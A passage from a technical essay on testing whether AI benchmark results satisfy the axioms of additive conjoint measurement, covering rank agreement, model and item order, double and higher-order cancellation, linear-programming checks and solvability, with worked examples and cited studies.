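W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

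W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every object has the same rank total. In the crossing example, the four models have the same order on both items, so their totals are 2, 4, 6 and 8, S is 20 and W is 1. For item order, item 1 is easier for two models and item 2 is easier for the other two, so both items have a total of 6 and W is 0. Perline and colleagues computed W separately for rows and columns because a single coefficient for the whole table would have hidden this difference.

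Perline and colleagues' results for human data give some idea of typical values of W. For the released prisoners, W was 0.895 for the order of the score groups but only 0.695 for the order of the items. For the Danish recruits, it was 0.921 for the score groups and 0.967 for the items. They took the higher values as further evidence that the recruits' data were closer to additive. But AI researchers should be careful about using these figures as a standard, because grouping people by total score builds in some agreement that a matrix with one AI model per row lacks.

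W also depends on the number of rankings, m. The average rank correlation between pairs of rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so W is close to that average only when there are many rankings. Unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.5 for two rankings and 0.05 for twenty. A W of 0.6 would therefore be almost meaningless with two rankings but would indicate substantial agreement with twenty.

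The usual significance test for Kendall's W only tests whether the rankings agree at all, whereas independence requires the true orders to agree perfectly. Almost any benchmark would pass the test, because strong models beat weak ones on most items. W also ignores the size of the differences between models. Noise alone can produce a low W when several models have nearly equal probabilities, and one large, real reversal among hundreds of items barely lowers it.

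### Deciding which reversals are real

To establish a reversal between two models, we need two real differences in opposite directions. In an invented example with 20 runs per model on each item, Model A solves item 1 in 14 runs and Model B in 9, while Model A solves item 2 in 8 runs and Model B in 12. A's lead on item 1 is 25 percentage points, about 1.65 standard errors. B's lead on item 2 is 20 points, about 1.3 standard errors. The first lead only just reaches the usual 5% threshold for a one-sided test and the second falls short, so these runs do not establish a reversal. With the same proportions in 200 runs per model on each item, the leads would be about 5.2 and 4.1 standard errors, and the reversal would be clear.

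Testing each lead at the 5% level is enough to keep the error rate for the pair at 5%. If there is no true reversal, at least one of the two leads is zero or in the opposite direction, and that lead passes its test no more than 5% of the time. This assumes that the researcher chose the models, the items and the direction of each lead before looking at the runs. Someone who tests 1,000 combinations can still expect up to 50 false reversals, so the threshold has to be stricter. For item order, the same calculation compares one model's success rates on two items with another model's on the same items.

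### Mokken's models and order-constrained tests

Psychologists have studied both kinds of order in nonparametric item response theory, which makes assumptions about the direction of the item curves but not their exact shape. Much of this theory goes back to Robert Mokken's 1971 work on scaling. His monotone homogeneity model assumes that one ability underlies the answers, that a respondent's answers to different items are independent given that ability (local independence), and that the probability of success never falls as ability rises. The last assumption corresponds to model order. His double monotonicity model adds that the item curves do not cross, which corresponds to item order. The Rasch model satisfies both models' assumptions, while the two-parameter model satisfies only those of monotone homogeneity.

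The theories treat ties slightly differently. Monotone homogeneity allows flat curves, so two models may have equal probabilities of success on one item and different probabilities on another. Strict independence does not allow this, as the discussion of tied marks showed. In practice, researchers test only for reversals, because a finite number of runs can't establish that two probabilities are exactly equal.

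Psychologists cannot observe a person's ability directly, so they test a consequence of the model. Tijmstra, Hoijtink and Sijtsma (2015), in *Evaluating Manifest Monotonicity Using Bayes Factors*, recommend grouping people by their rest score, which is their total on all the other items. If local independence holds and success rises with ability, the proportion who solve the remaining item should never fall as the rest score rises. Psychologists call this property manifest monotonicity. AI models can be tested more directly by running them repeatedly, without grouping them or assuming local independence between items.

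An order-constrained test compares two fits to the same data. One uses the observed proportions, and the other uses the best-fitting probabilities that never decrease along the chosen order. If the constraint makes the data much less likely, that is evidence against the order. The threshold for "much less likely" is hard to set because it depends on the true probabilities. Tijmstra and colleagues explain that the standard tests set it using a borderline case in which success is unrelated to the score. This protects against false alarms, but the borderline case is implausible for most test items, and using it can make the test miss real violations.

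A non-significant result is also weak support for monotonicity, because the test may have had too little data. Tijmstra and colleagues therefore propose Bayes factors, which can measure evidence for an order as well as against it. They also define a looser hypothesis, essential monotonicity, that permits reversals only between neighbouring score groups. This could be useful for AI matrices in which adjacent rows are slightly different versions of one model. But even neighbouring models cannot reverse order in an additive table, so a matrix that satisfied only the looser hypothesis would still violate independence.

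### Model order on six AI benchmarks

The closest published work to an independence test on AI data is a test of model order. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran six models 20 times on each item of six benchmarks. They ordered the models by accuracy on each benchmark, then tested each item separately against that order. They did this with three sets of models: six sizes of Qwen3, six sizes of Qwen2.5, and a mix of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results concern fairly small open models.

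For example, the six Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, answered one MMLU item correctly in 20, 0, 20, 19, 0 and 1 of 20 runs. To find the best fit in which success rates never fall as the models get larger, we pool neighbouring models whose rates fall, give them their average rate, and repeat until no falls remain. Here, all six models end up at 0.5. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between this fit and one that uses each model's observed success rate. It is 150.47 for this item. An invented item with 2, 6, 5, 12, 11 and 18 correct answers needs only two small adjustments, and its statistic is about 0.23.

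Hu and colleagues judged the size of each statistic by simulation. They took 217 sets of probabilities that obey the order, simulated 200,000 results from each, and compared the observed statistic with the results from whichever set made a large statistic most likely. They flagged an item if, even with that set, no more than 5% of the simulated statistics were at least as large as the observed one. The table gives the percentage of items flagged.

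| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.25 | 48.21 | 57.59 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 31.80 | 26.78 | 31.04 |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 25.28 | 25.82 | 36.96 |
| PopQA (short factual answers) | 20.04 | 20.34 | 27.48 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.87 | 3.79 | 28.13 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8.18 | 4.25 | 7.27 |

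If every item kept the same order, the test should flag at most about 5% of them. Sampling error could explain the two lowest figures, but the rates on GPQA are around ten times that limit. The jump on GSM8K, from 3.79% to 28.13%, suggests that models from one family may agree with one another more than models from different developers do. A researcher who used only one family of models for the rows could therefore make independence look better supported than it is.

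The study ranked the models using the same items it tested, and its simulations treated that ranking as known. This is unlikely to explain the high rates. A single item has little effect on an average over hundreds of others. Two nearly equal models may be ranked in the wrong order, as with the two smallest Qwen3 models on GPQA, which scored 29.0% and 29.7%. But if one of them were truly ahead on every item, with such a small average gap they could differ greatly on only a few items. The 5% threshold applies to each item separately, however, so an individual flag on a benchmark with thousands of items could be a false alarm. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their finite set of simulated probabilities does not guarantee the 5% rate.

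A more serious problem is that some flags come from broken questions. In the MMLU item above, which is about naming a fallacy, the options include both "irrelevant conclusion" and "ignoratio elenchi", which are the same thing. Only the first is correct in the answer key, and the models split between the two. A flagged GPQA item has the correct answer listed twice, with only one copy marked correct. Hu and colleagues present one such case from each benchmark, which isn't enough to estimate the share of flagged items that are faulty. Until someone reviews the rest, the table gives the rate at which model order fails on these benchmarks as published, which may be higher than the rate on sound questions.

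The number of runs also affects the verdict. When Hu and colleagues used only 5 of the 20 runs, the verdict stayed the same for 94.0% of the GSM8K items but for only 64.8% of the GPQA items.

The study directly tests the order of models but not the order of items. The same method would work for items by taking one model at a time, arranging a modest number of items from hard to easy using separate data, and testing whether the model's success rate ever falls along that order. None of the AI studies discussed here does this.

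### Models that favour particular answers

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for patterns in which models succeed on which items. They used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard for 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Their statistical model places language models and items on a two-dimensional map and lowers the log-odds of success as the distance between them grows:

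ln[p(i, j) / (1 − p(i, j))] = θ(i) + β(j) − distance(i, j)

β(j) is the easiness of item j. Without the distance term, this is the Rasch model. The distance term lets one language model do better near one region of the map and another do better elsewhere, so the order of models can change from item to item, and the order of items can change from model to model.

On the resulting map, items often lay near others with the same correct answer. The clearest examples come from Web of Lies, a set of 250 logic puzzles with yes-or-no answers. The model BgGPT solved all 122 puzzles whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. The records show only whether each answer was right, but we would see these results if BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No".

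Luo and colleagues were not testing independence and chose these models as illustrations, but the example is hard to reconcile with models keeping the same order across puzzles. The gap is far too large to be chance, even after a search through 1,348 models. Pooling the puzzles into two groups cannot explain it either. Pooling can create a false reversal in the order of items but not of models, because if Hebrew-Gemma were at least as good as BgGPT on every puzzle, it would also be at least as good on the average of any group of puzzles.

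Two models with similar scores can change order from one group of items to another. OpenBuddy and Smaug, both 70-billion-parameter models, differ by seven correct answers over all 5,761 items, yet OpenBuddy does better on questions about the order of adjectives and Smaug does better on logical deduction. Two versions of a Mistral model, CPO and RDPO, are nearly level on a task about humorous edits to names, but CPO leads by about 30 percentage points when the correct option is A, and RDPO leads by about 35 when it is C. The researchers picked these pairs from a very large number of possible comparisons, so the examples show that such reversals occur but not how common they are.

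More general evidence comes from predicting withheld answers. On a sample of 100 language models, adding the map reduced the average prediction error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332, and the error fell in all ten overlapping splits of the data. The comparison model already allowed each language model to have its own strengths for each combination of task and correct answer, so the improvement means that differences between language models vary from item to item in ways the comparison model missed. But differences can vary without any change of order, as they do under the two-parameter model. The comparison model also had no item slopes, so the map may have picked up some of what slopes would have explained. The result is therefore relevant to independence but does not test it.

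Answer format also affects the pattern. In a separate experiment with 18 models and 2,399 items, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same but scored either the full text of each option or just its letter. Items with the same correct answer clustered more strongly on the map when letters were scored. A preference for certain letters could also contribute to the high failure rate on GPQA, where the smallest models score close to chance and may be consistently choosing the same letter. Before attributing a reversal to ability, it makes sense to check whether it persists when the options are reordered or when their text is scored.

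### Scalability coefficients and bad items

Mokken's approach also includes scalability coefficients, which measure how strongly results on an item are associated with results on the rest of a test. AI researchers use similar measures to find faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* adds up an item's covariances with all the other items across models, scales the sum by the variation expected from chance, and flags the item if the result is negative. Using this and two related measures on nine benchmarks, it found that up to 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws.

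Although the paper derives its rule from the Rasch model, the proof that the covariances cannot be negative assumes only local independence and that success rises with ability. Two quantities that both rise with the same ability cannot have a negative covariance. The rule therefore tests monotone homogeneity. The two crossing items would pass it easily, because stronger models do better on both, so passing is not evidence that items keep the same order.

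In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) measure, for each pair of items, how much of the variation in one item a non-decreasing function of the other can explain. They give each result a sign for the direction of the relationship and average the results over all pairs. The resulting coefficient ranked a known bad item as more suspicious than a sound one with probability 0.908 on a set of high-school mathematics questions, 0.873 on GSM8K and 0.861 on five MMLU subjects. The corresponding probabilities for ordinary correlation were 0.889, 0.872 and 0.865. The small differences are unsurprising because items are marked right or wrong, so the function has only two possible inputs.

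These coefficients give some evidence about model order but do not test whether it stays the same across items. A clearly negative value suggests that the models' order on an item differs from their order on the rest of the benchmark. A value can be positive even when many pairs of models switch order, because a few large differences between weak and strong models are enough to make two items correlate. Hardy and colleagues warn that the method may flag too many items if a benchmark measures several abilities, so a low value does not necessarily mean that the question is faulty.

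### Item difficulty across languages

One recent AI study, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), used Kendall's W, but with each language providing a ranking of the items. The study used translated versions of the same questions to test 102 language models on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 general-knowledge questions in 7 languages. It then fitted a Rasch model in each language and checked whether the items kept the same order of difficulty.

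For the mathematics problems, W was 0.544, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.50 between languages. Unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.09. The difficulty orders were fairly similar in German and Russian (correlation 0.718) but only weakly related in French and Telugu (0.190). For the general-knowledge questions, W ranged from 0.514 to 0.659 across subject areas and was higher on average for science and medicine than for other subjects. Estimation error probably explains only part of the disagreement, because when Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and fitted more complex item response models to each, the two sets of item estimates within a language agreed strongly.

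Comparing item rankings across languages would test independence in a design with language as a third factor, where items would have to keep the same order in every language. It does not test whether items keep the same order for every AI model, because each language's ranking pools about a hundred AI models and the Rasch model used to produce it assumes one item order for all of them. In a two-factor matrix, the comparison mainly affects the choice of columns. A translated question can differ in difficulty from the original, so each language version needs its own column.

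## Checking double and higher-order cancellation, and judging solvability

If independence holds, it determines the order of many pairs of cells in the matrix of models and items. For example, a stronger model must do better on an easier item than a weaker model does on a harder one. Independence doesn't determine whether a weaker model does better on an easy item than a stronger model does on a hard one. These comparisons carry information about the size of the gaps between models and between items, and double cancellation is the simplest condition they must satisfy if the data are additive.

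### A worked violation

The probabilities in this invented 3×3 block rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds.

| | Item 1 (hard) | Item 2 | Item 3 (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Model C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

In two comparisons, the stronger model wins despite facing the harder item. Model B on item 1 (0.30) beats Model A on item 2 (0.20), and Model C on item 2 (0.70) beats Model B on item 3 (0.60). If the block were additive, with a number φ for each model and a number ψ for each item, these results would mean

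φ(B) + ψ(1) > φ(A) + ψ(2)

φ(C) + ψ(2) > φ(B) + ψ(3)

Adding the two inequalities gives

φ(B) + φ(C) + ψ(1) + ψ(2) > φ(A) + φ(B) + ψ(2) + ψ(3)

Since φ(B) and ψ(2) appear on both sides, they cancel, which leaves

φ(C) + ψ(1) > φ(A) + ψ(3)

Model C should therefore do better on item 1 than Model A does on item 3. In the table it does worse, with 0.40 against 0.55. No choice of numbers fits all three comparisons, and rescaling the probabilities doesn't help because it leaves their order unchanged. In the earlier example of a violation, all three inequalities were reversed, so a full check has to look for both patterns.

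We cannot tell from the violation which cell is anomalous, because the block would become additive if Model A scored 0.35 on item 3, if Model C scored 0.56 on item 1, or if Model A scored 0.35 on item 2. The violation therefore does not justify deleting a particular item or model. The example also treats the rates as exact. With estimated rates, chance might explain any of the three gaps.

A steep item between two flat ones can make double cancellation fail. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and the two-parameter model holds. Item 2 has slope 2 and difficulty 0, while items 1 and 3 have slope 0.5 and difficulties of 3.4 and −3.4. The item curves cross only outside this range of abilities, so independence holds for these three models. The middle model does better on item 1 (15%) than the weakest does on item 2 (12%), and the strongest does better on item 2 (88%) than the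 middle model does on item 3 (85%). Additivity then requires the strongest model to do better on item 1 than the weakest does on item 3, but the strongest gets 23% and the weakest gets 77%. Testing double cancellation can therefore detect unequal slopes that a check of item order would miss.

### How little one pass tells us

Mallows and Vanderbei (2015), in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, asked which orderings of a table's cells can arise from adding a number for the row to a number for the column. With the row and column orders fixed and no ties, the nine cells of a 3×3 block can fall in 42 orders. Of these, 36 are additive and six violate double cancellation, three in each direction. The worked block has the same order as their example of a violation.

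In 20 of the 42 orders, the two premises point in opposite directions: the cell with the stronger model ranks higher in one comparison, and the cell with the easier item ranks higher in the other. In the remaining 22, the premises point the same way, and the conclusion holds in 16 and fails in six. A block whose order was drawn at random from the 42, each equally likely, would therefore pass six times out of seven.

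Larger tables are much less likely to pass by chance. Arbuckle and Larimer in 1976 and McClelland in 1977 published counts of this kind for conjoint measurement. The counts below come from Mallows and Vanderbei and are again for tables with a fixed order of rows and columns and no ties.

| Size of table | Possible orders | Additive orders | Additive share | Non-additive orders that pass double cancellation |
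|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 42 | 36 | 86% | 0 |
| 3×4 | 462 | 295 | 64% | 8 |
| 3×5 | 6,006 | 2,583 | 43% | 190 |
| 4×4 | 24,024 | 6,660 | 28% | 932 |
| 3×6 | 87,516 | 23,580 | 27% | 3,152 |

Entry *A211400* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences extends the counts to 3×7 tables, where 221,680 orders, or about 16%, are additive. An example in the entry still gives 18 non-additive 3×3 orders, but the entry's table lists 36 additive ones, which leaves six. Araujo, Black and colleagues (2023) proved in *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux* that the additive share tends to zero as tables with at least three rows and three columns grow.

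Mallows and Vanderbei proved that a table with only two rows or two columns is always additive if independence holds. Two models that satisfy independence therefore cannot violate double cancellation or any higher-order condition, no matter how many items they answer. Comparing two models can test additivity only by checking whether items keep their order.

Even a random order passes a 3×3 test 86% of the time, so a single pass on a table this small is almost no evidence for additivity. These shares do not give the chance that a non-additive benchmark passes, because real results are not random orders. If the items had slightly unequal slopes, most blocks would still pass, and a researcher would need many models and items to notice the problem.

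### Blocks that seem untestable

Perline and colleagues sorted blocks into three classes: those that satisfy double cancellation, those that violate it, and those that are not testable because the two premises point in opposite directions. The psychologist Joel Michell rejected the last class in *Some problems in testing the double cancellation condition in conjoint measurement* (1988), arguing that if all the cells are filled, every block classed as untestable in fact satisfies double cancellation.

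We can see why by changing one cell of the worked block, so that Model A scores 0.35 on item 2 instead of 0.20. Model A on item 2 now beats Model B on item 1 (0.35 against 0.30), while Model C on item 2 still beats Model B on item 3 (0.70 against 0.60). The premises disagree, and Perline and colleagues would call the block untestable. But we can start from a different pair of comparisons. Model A on item 3 beats Model C on item 1 (0.55 against 0.40), so

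φ(A) + ψ(3) > φ(C) + ψ(1)

φ(C) + ψ(2) > φ(B) + ψ(3)

Adding these inequalities and cancelling φ(C) and ψ(3) leaves φ(A) + ψ(2) > φ(B) + ψ(1). Model A should therefore beat Model B in the first comparison. It does, so the block passes a test it could have failed.

The same thing happens whenever the premises disagree. Under additivity, two of the three comparisons can predict the third, and a complete block always contains a pair that does. Mallows and Vanderbei's count is consistent with this, since all 20 orders with conflicting premises are among the 36 additive ones.

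Michell also showed that each 3×3 block needs only one test of double cancellation. Passing that test, together with independence, is necessary and sufficient for the block to be additive, so there is no need to repeat it with the models and items relabelled. His argument requires complete blocks. A block may remain undecided if a model never attempted one of the items or if two rates are too close to rank.

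The violation rate depends on which class of blocks is counted in the denominator. Perline and colleagues divided the number of violations by the number of testable blocks. In Michell's view, the denominator should include every complete block, which lowers the rate. Either rate is usable, but studies can be compared only if they use the same one.

### Perline, Wright and Wainer's two tables

Both tables that Perline and colleagues tested contain human data. For the released prisoners, they left out the eight people with a perfect score, which left eight score groups and nine items. Choosing three of each gives 4,704 blocks. The Danish recruits' table has 13 score groups and seven groups of items, which gives 10,010 blocks.

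They checked every block in two directions. When rows and columns are in order, independence already settles every comparison in Direction 1. Direction 2 is the test in the worked example, and its results are in the table below. The rate for all blocks uses Michell's counting method.

| Direction 2 | Released prisoners | Danish recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Not testable | 1,788 | 4,424 |
| Satisfied | 2,226 | 4,961 |
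| Violated | 690 | 625 |
| Violations among testable blocks | 23.7% | 11.2% |
| Violations among all blocks | 14.7% | 6.2% |

The manual for Domingue's R package gives violation rates of about 9% and 4% for the same data. The paper reports them as 9.27% and 4.01%, but these rates pool both directions. Direction 1 added 4,558 testable blocks for the prisoners, with three violations, and 10,010 for the recruits, with none. The pooled rates therefore make both tables look more additive than the real test does.

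If all 42 possible orders were equally likely, 27% of testable blocks and 14% of all blocks would violate double cancellation. The prisoner data violated it about as often as random orders would, at 24% and 15%. The recruits' rates were less than half as high. This comparison is approximate because the prisoner table contains ties and many reversals in the order of its items (W was only 0.695).

Perline and colleagues compared the prisoner data with a different baseline, a 1972 study of loudness by Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt in which between 0.2% and 2.6% of testable blocks failed. They concluded that the prisoner data fell well short of a good fit. They did not apply this baseline to the recruits' data, although the recruits' failure rate of 11.2% is more than four times the highest rate in the loudness study. The recruits' answers look additive compared with the prisoners', but it is less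 clear that they are additive by an absolute standard.

One violation in the prisoner data has the same order as the worked block. Each figure is the proportion of a score group with a favourable record on the item.

| | Finished school | Few prior incarcerations | No drug history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 3 (61 people) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Score of 4 (84 people) | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Score of 5 (82 people) | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

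Both premises hold, since 0.24 exceeds 0.18 and 0.73 exceeds 0.70, but the conclusion fails because 0.33 is far below 0.67. The middle item is much steeper than the other two, as in the invented example with unequal slopes. However, the gaps in both premises are smaller than one standard error, so the violation could be due to chance even though the gap in the conclusion could not.

Each cell of the prisoner table belongs to 588 blocks, so a single unusual proportion can produce many of the 690 violations. Because the violations are not separate pieces of evidence, Perline and colleagues said that they could not assign a statistical significance to the violation rate.

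They also compared the Rasch model's estimates with those of MONANOVA, a program that searches for the order-preserving rescaling that brings a table closest to additivity. Stress, the misfit that remains after the best rescaling, was 27.1% for the prisoners and 9.5% for the recruits. By a rule of thumb from a related field, 20% is already a poor fit. Yet the two methods gave almost identical scales for both tables, with correlations between 0.985 and 0.997. Close agreement between two additive methods therefore doesn't show that the data are additive, since the methods also agreed on the table that failed.

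The usual fit statistics could also have been misleading. The Rasch model's overall fit to the prisoner data looked, if anything, too good, and only one of the nine items fitted poorly when tested separately. But six of the nine failed a test of whether their difficulty was stable across score groups. AI researchers who report a good overall fit for a Rasch model should not assume that the cancellation axioms hold.

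### Where double cancellation stops being enough

Independence and double cancellation guarantee that a 3×3 block is additive, but they don't guarantee it for a table with one more model or item. As the counts above show, eight of the 462 possible orders of a 3×4 table pass double cancellation in every 3×3 block but are not additive. The invented table below has one of these orders.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
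|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Every row and column rises, and all four 3×3 blocks satisfy double cancellation. But four of the comparisons contradict one another:

1. Model B on item 1 (0.20) beats Model A on item 3 (0.15), so B's lead over A exceeds the difference between items 1 and 3.
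2. Model B on item 3 (0.55) beats Model C on item 1 (0.50), so the difference between items 1 and 3 exceeds C's lead over B.
3. Model C on item 2 (0.65) beats Model B on item 4 (0.60), so C's lead over B exceeds the difference between items 2 and 4.
4. Model A on item 4 (0.40) beats Model B on item 2 (0.30), so the difference between items 2 and 4 exceeds B's lead over A.

Following the chain round, B's lead over A would have to be larger than itself.

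This violates higher-order cancellation. The winning cells and the losing cells each contain Model B twice, Models A and C once, and every item once. In *A Basic Set of Cancellation Violating Sequences for Finite Two-Dimensional Non-Additive Measurement*, Ng (2023) states that a two-factor table without ties is additive if and only if it contains no such list of comparisons. This is the two-factor case of a general theorem that goes back to Dana Scott's 1964 paper.

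*A minimal set of cancellation violating sequences for finite two-dimensional non-additive measurement* (Li and Ng, 2016) arranges the conditions by number of comparisons, as C(2), C(3) and so on. Independence is C(2), double cancellation is C(3), and the example violates C(4). A table of a given size has a highest condition that needs checking, but this limit and the number of distinct conditions both grow with the table. Conditions with up to four comparisons are enough for 3×5 and 4×4 tables without ties. Among 3×6 tables, Mallows and Vanderbei found 40 orders that passed all of these conditions but were not additive, and they needed eight new conditions to account for them. For 5×5 tables, Ng found 410 basic conditions beyond those inherited from smaller tables. Finding the simplest sufficient set for tables of every size remains an open problem.

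According to *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, Michell holds that evidence that an attribute is quantitative must cover every order of cancellation, because satisfying single cancellation alone supports only an ordering. The same summary says that item curves that rise without crossing guarantee all the cancellation conditions. This is not true in general, because the item curves in the worked 3×3 block rise without crossing but violate double cancellation.

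### Testing every condition with a linear programme

Researchers can test the conditions without listing them by checking whether any numbers for the models and items reproduce the order of the cells. Each comparison between two cells is a linear inequality in those numbers, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can determine whether all the inequalities have a common solution.

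Write A2 for Model A on item 2, and so on. From lowest to highest, the cells of the worked block are

A1, A2, B1, C1, B2, A3, B3, C2, C3

Mallows and Vanderbei's programme requires each cell's sum to exceed that of the cell ranked just below it by at least ε, keeps all the numbers between 0 and 1, and makes ε as large as possible. The table has an additive representation exactly when the largest possible ε is positive. A table with m models and n items needs only mn − 1 inequalities, one for each pair of cells next to each other in the ranking, because the rest follow from these. A modern solver can easily handle a table of 20 models and 50 items, which has 999 inequalities and 70 numbers to find.

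When there is no solution, the solver can also show why. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities, guarantees that some of the inequalities then add up to a contradiction, perhaps after we count some of them more than once. Solvers usually report the weights. In the worked block, four inequalities have a weight of one and the rest have a weight of zero:

A2 < B1, C1 < B2, B2 < A3, B3 < C2

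Adding them and cancelling B2 gives A2 + C1 + B3 < B1 + A3 + C2. Both sides contain each model once and each item once, so in an additive table they would be equal. This is the violation of double cancellation we found by hand. The same reasoning proves the harder half of Scott's theorem, because any non-additive table must produce such a list.

In every case that Mallows and Vanderbei classified, the contradiction needed each cell at most once. Araujo and colleagues conjecture that this is always true, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a researcher can always find a contradiction that is a simple list of paired cells.

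A successful run returns a number for each model and item. If Model A scored 0.35 on item 3 instead of 0.55, the worked block would have a solution with models at 0, 8 and 13 and items at 0, 6 and 10. Many other solutions would fit equally well, so this one wouldn't show that B's lead over A is 1.6 times C's lead over B. To find the range of possible leads, we can fix B's lead over A at 1 and use the solver to find the smallest and largest possible lead of C over B. In this block, that lead can be anything between 0 and 1, so the nine cells establish only that it is smaller than B's lead over A. A larger table would usually narrow the range, and reporting the range would show readers how tightly the order of the cells constrains the size of each gap.

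The programme can also handle incomplete or uncertain comparisons, because the researcher can leave out the inequalities that the data do not settle. *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement* (Tversky, 1967) provides theoretical support for this, giving a necessary and sufficient condition for a numerical representation that also covers finite and partially ordered data. Leaving out inequalities makes the test easier to pass, so a report should state how many remain. Including all of them is usually worse. In a matrix of 1,000 cells, the average gap between neighbouring success rates is about 0.001, and sampling error will put many neighbours in the wrong order. The programme would then almost certainly find no solution, even if the true probabilities were additive.

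### Solvability and the Archimedean axiom

Solvability is a claim about the items and models that could exist. If no item in a matrix exactly offsets the difference between two models, a suitable item may still exist outside it. Any additive finite table can be extended to satisfy both solvability and the Archimedean axiom. We take the numbers that represent the table and imagine an item and a model for every other real number. The enlarged table still agrees with every observed cell. No finite table can therefore refute either axiom on its own.

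A finite table can, however, show that the axioms are not all true. The 3×4 example satisfies independence and double cancellation but is not additive. If both axioms also held for every other possible model and item, and solvability and the Archimedean axiom held too, then by the representation theorem the full table would be additive, including these 12 cells. At least one of these assumptions must therefore be false. We cannot tell which, because double cancellation might fail on an item that nobody has written yet.

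The Archimedean axiom matters in practice when the scores of two models do not overlap. Suppose Model A scores between 5% and 20% on every item, Model B scores between 70% and 95%, and both models rank the items in the same order. An additive representation then fits the table with any gap between the two models that is larger than the spread of the items. The data set no upper limit on the gap, and even an infinite one would give the cells the same order. Adding items of the same kind won't help. The researcher needs either intermediate models or items that vary more in difficulty, so that Model A scores higher on the easiest items than Model B does on the hardest. If a chain of, say, seven equal steps then leads from one model to the other, the gap is finite in those units. This supports the axiom for that pair of models but does not prove it in general.

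Solvability is easier to support with evidence, because researchers can write items to a target difficulty. Suppose Model A solves an item 40% of the time, and we want an item that Model C also solves 40% of the time. With long multiplication, we could add digits until C's success rate falls to 40%. If it falls from 65% at six digits to 15% at seven, we need a finer adjustment, such as changing the number of carries. Each match that holds on fresh runs, within a stated margin, is evidence for solvability in that part of the scale. Restricted solvability requires a match only when, as here, C succeeds more often than the target rate on one item and less often on another.

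The match has to come from a single item or from a class of equally difficult items. Drawing at random between the six-digit and seven-digit problems, in the right proportion, gives Model C a success rate of exactly 40%, but it pools items of different difficulty, which can break additivity, as shown earlier.

Solvability also requires models that match a target, and researchers cannot build a model to order in the same way. They could get close by varying a model's limit on reasoning tokens or by using checkpoints saved during training, treating each setting or checkpoint as its own row. These rows would also have to pass the independence test, and they might not, because a longer reasoning limit could help greatly with mathematics but hardly at all with factual recall.

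A failed search for a matching item is hard to interpret, since a better item writer might find one. Sometimes the item format explains the failure. If a weak model scores 10% on an open question, no four-option question is likely to bring a strong model down to 10%, because guessing alone gives about 25%. Open questions may still provide a match.

Matched items also make double cancellation a much stricter test. Suppose Model B's success rate on item 1 is 40%, and the researcher adjusts item 2 until Model A's success rate on it is also 40%. Model C's success rate on item 2 is 60%, and the researcher adjusts item 3 until Model B's success rate on it is also 60%. Additivity predicts that Model A's success rate on item 3 equals Model C's on item 1. Independence requires only that both rates lie between 40% and 60%. Six out of seven random orders satisfy the ordinary test, but a difference between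 these two rates in either direction violates the matched test's prediction.

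## Testing 3×3 blocks when the data contain error

The cancellation axioms concern true cell probabilities, but researchers only have estimates. Researchers who count the 3×3 blocks whose estimates break double cancellation treat every difference between two estimates as real. Perline and colleagues knew of this difficulty and quoted the psychologist Norman Cliff's complaint that axiomatic measurement theory had failed to cope with inconsistent data. However, their violation rates made no allowance for sampling error, as Student and Read (2025) point out in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*.

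A raw count of violations can be too high or too low. Suppose the Rasch model holds for three AI models with equally spaced abilities and three items whose difficulties are spaced by the same step. This block is perfectly additive, but all three comparisons in the double cancellation test are exact ties. Model A on item 2 equals Model B on item 1, B on item 3 equals C on item 2, and A on item 3 equals C on item 1. Chance therefore decides which cell in each pair looks higher. The two premises point the same way half the time, and the conclusion then contradicts them half the time, so about one such block in four appears to violate the axiom. The rate is only about 17% with 20 runs per cell, because some of the observed proportions are also tied, and it rises slightly with more runs.

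Chance can also hide a real violation. The 3×3 block worked through earlier truly violates double cancellation, but if researchers ran each cell 20 times, the violation would appear in the observed proportions only about 40% of the time.

Student and Read illustrate the problem with a hypothetical 20-item test, showing the proportion of each score group that solved three of the items.

| | Item X | Item Y | Item Z |
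|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 6 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Score of 9 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Score of 14 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

If these proportions were exact, the block would violate independence, because the middle group does better than the top group on item Y, but it would satisfy double cancellation. The premises of double cancellation hold (0.61 exceeds 0.36, and 0.76 exceeds 0.69), so the lowest group should do at least as well on item Z as the top group does on item X, and it does, by 0.70 to 0.45. Student and Read write that the block would violate both axioms, but they appear to have compared 0.70 with the wrong cell. The violation of independence depends on a gap of only 0.03, which would be less than half a standard error with 100 people in each group.

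### Estimating cell probabilities under the axioms
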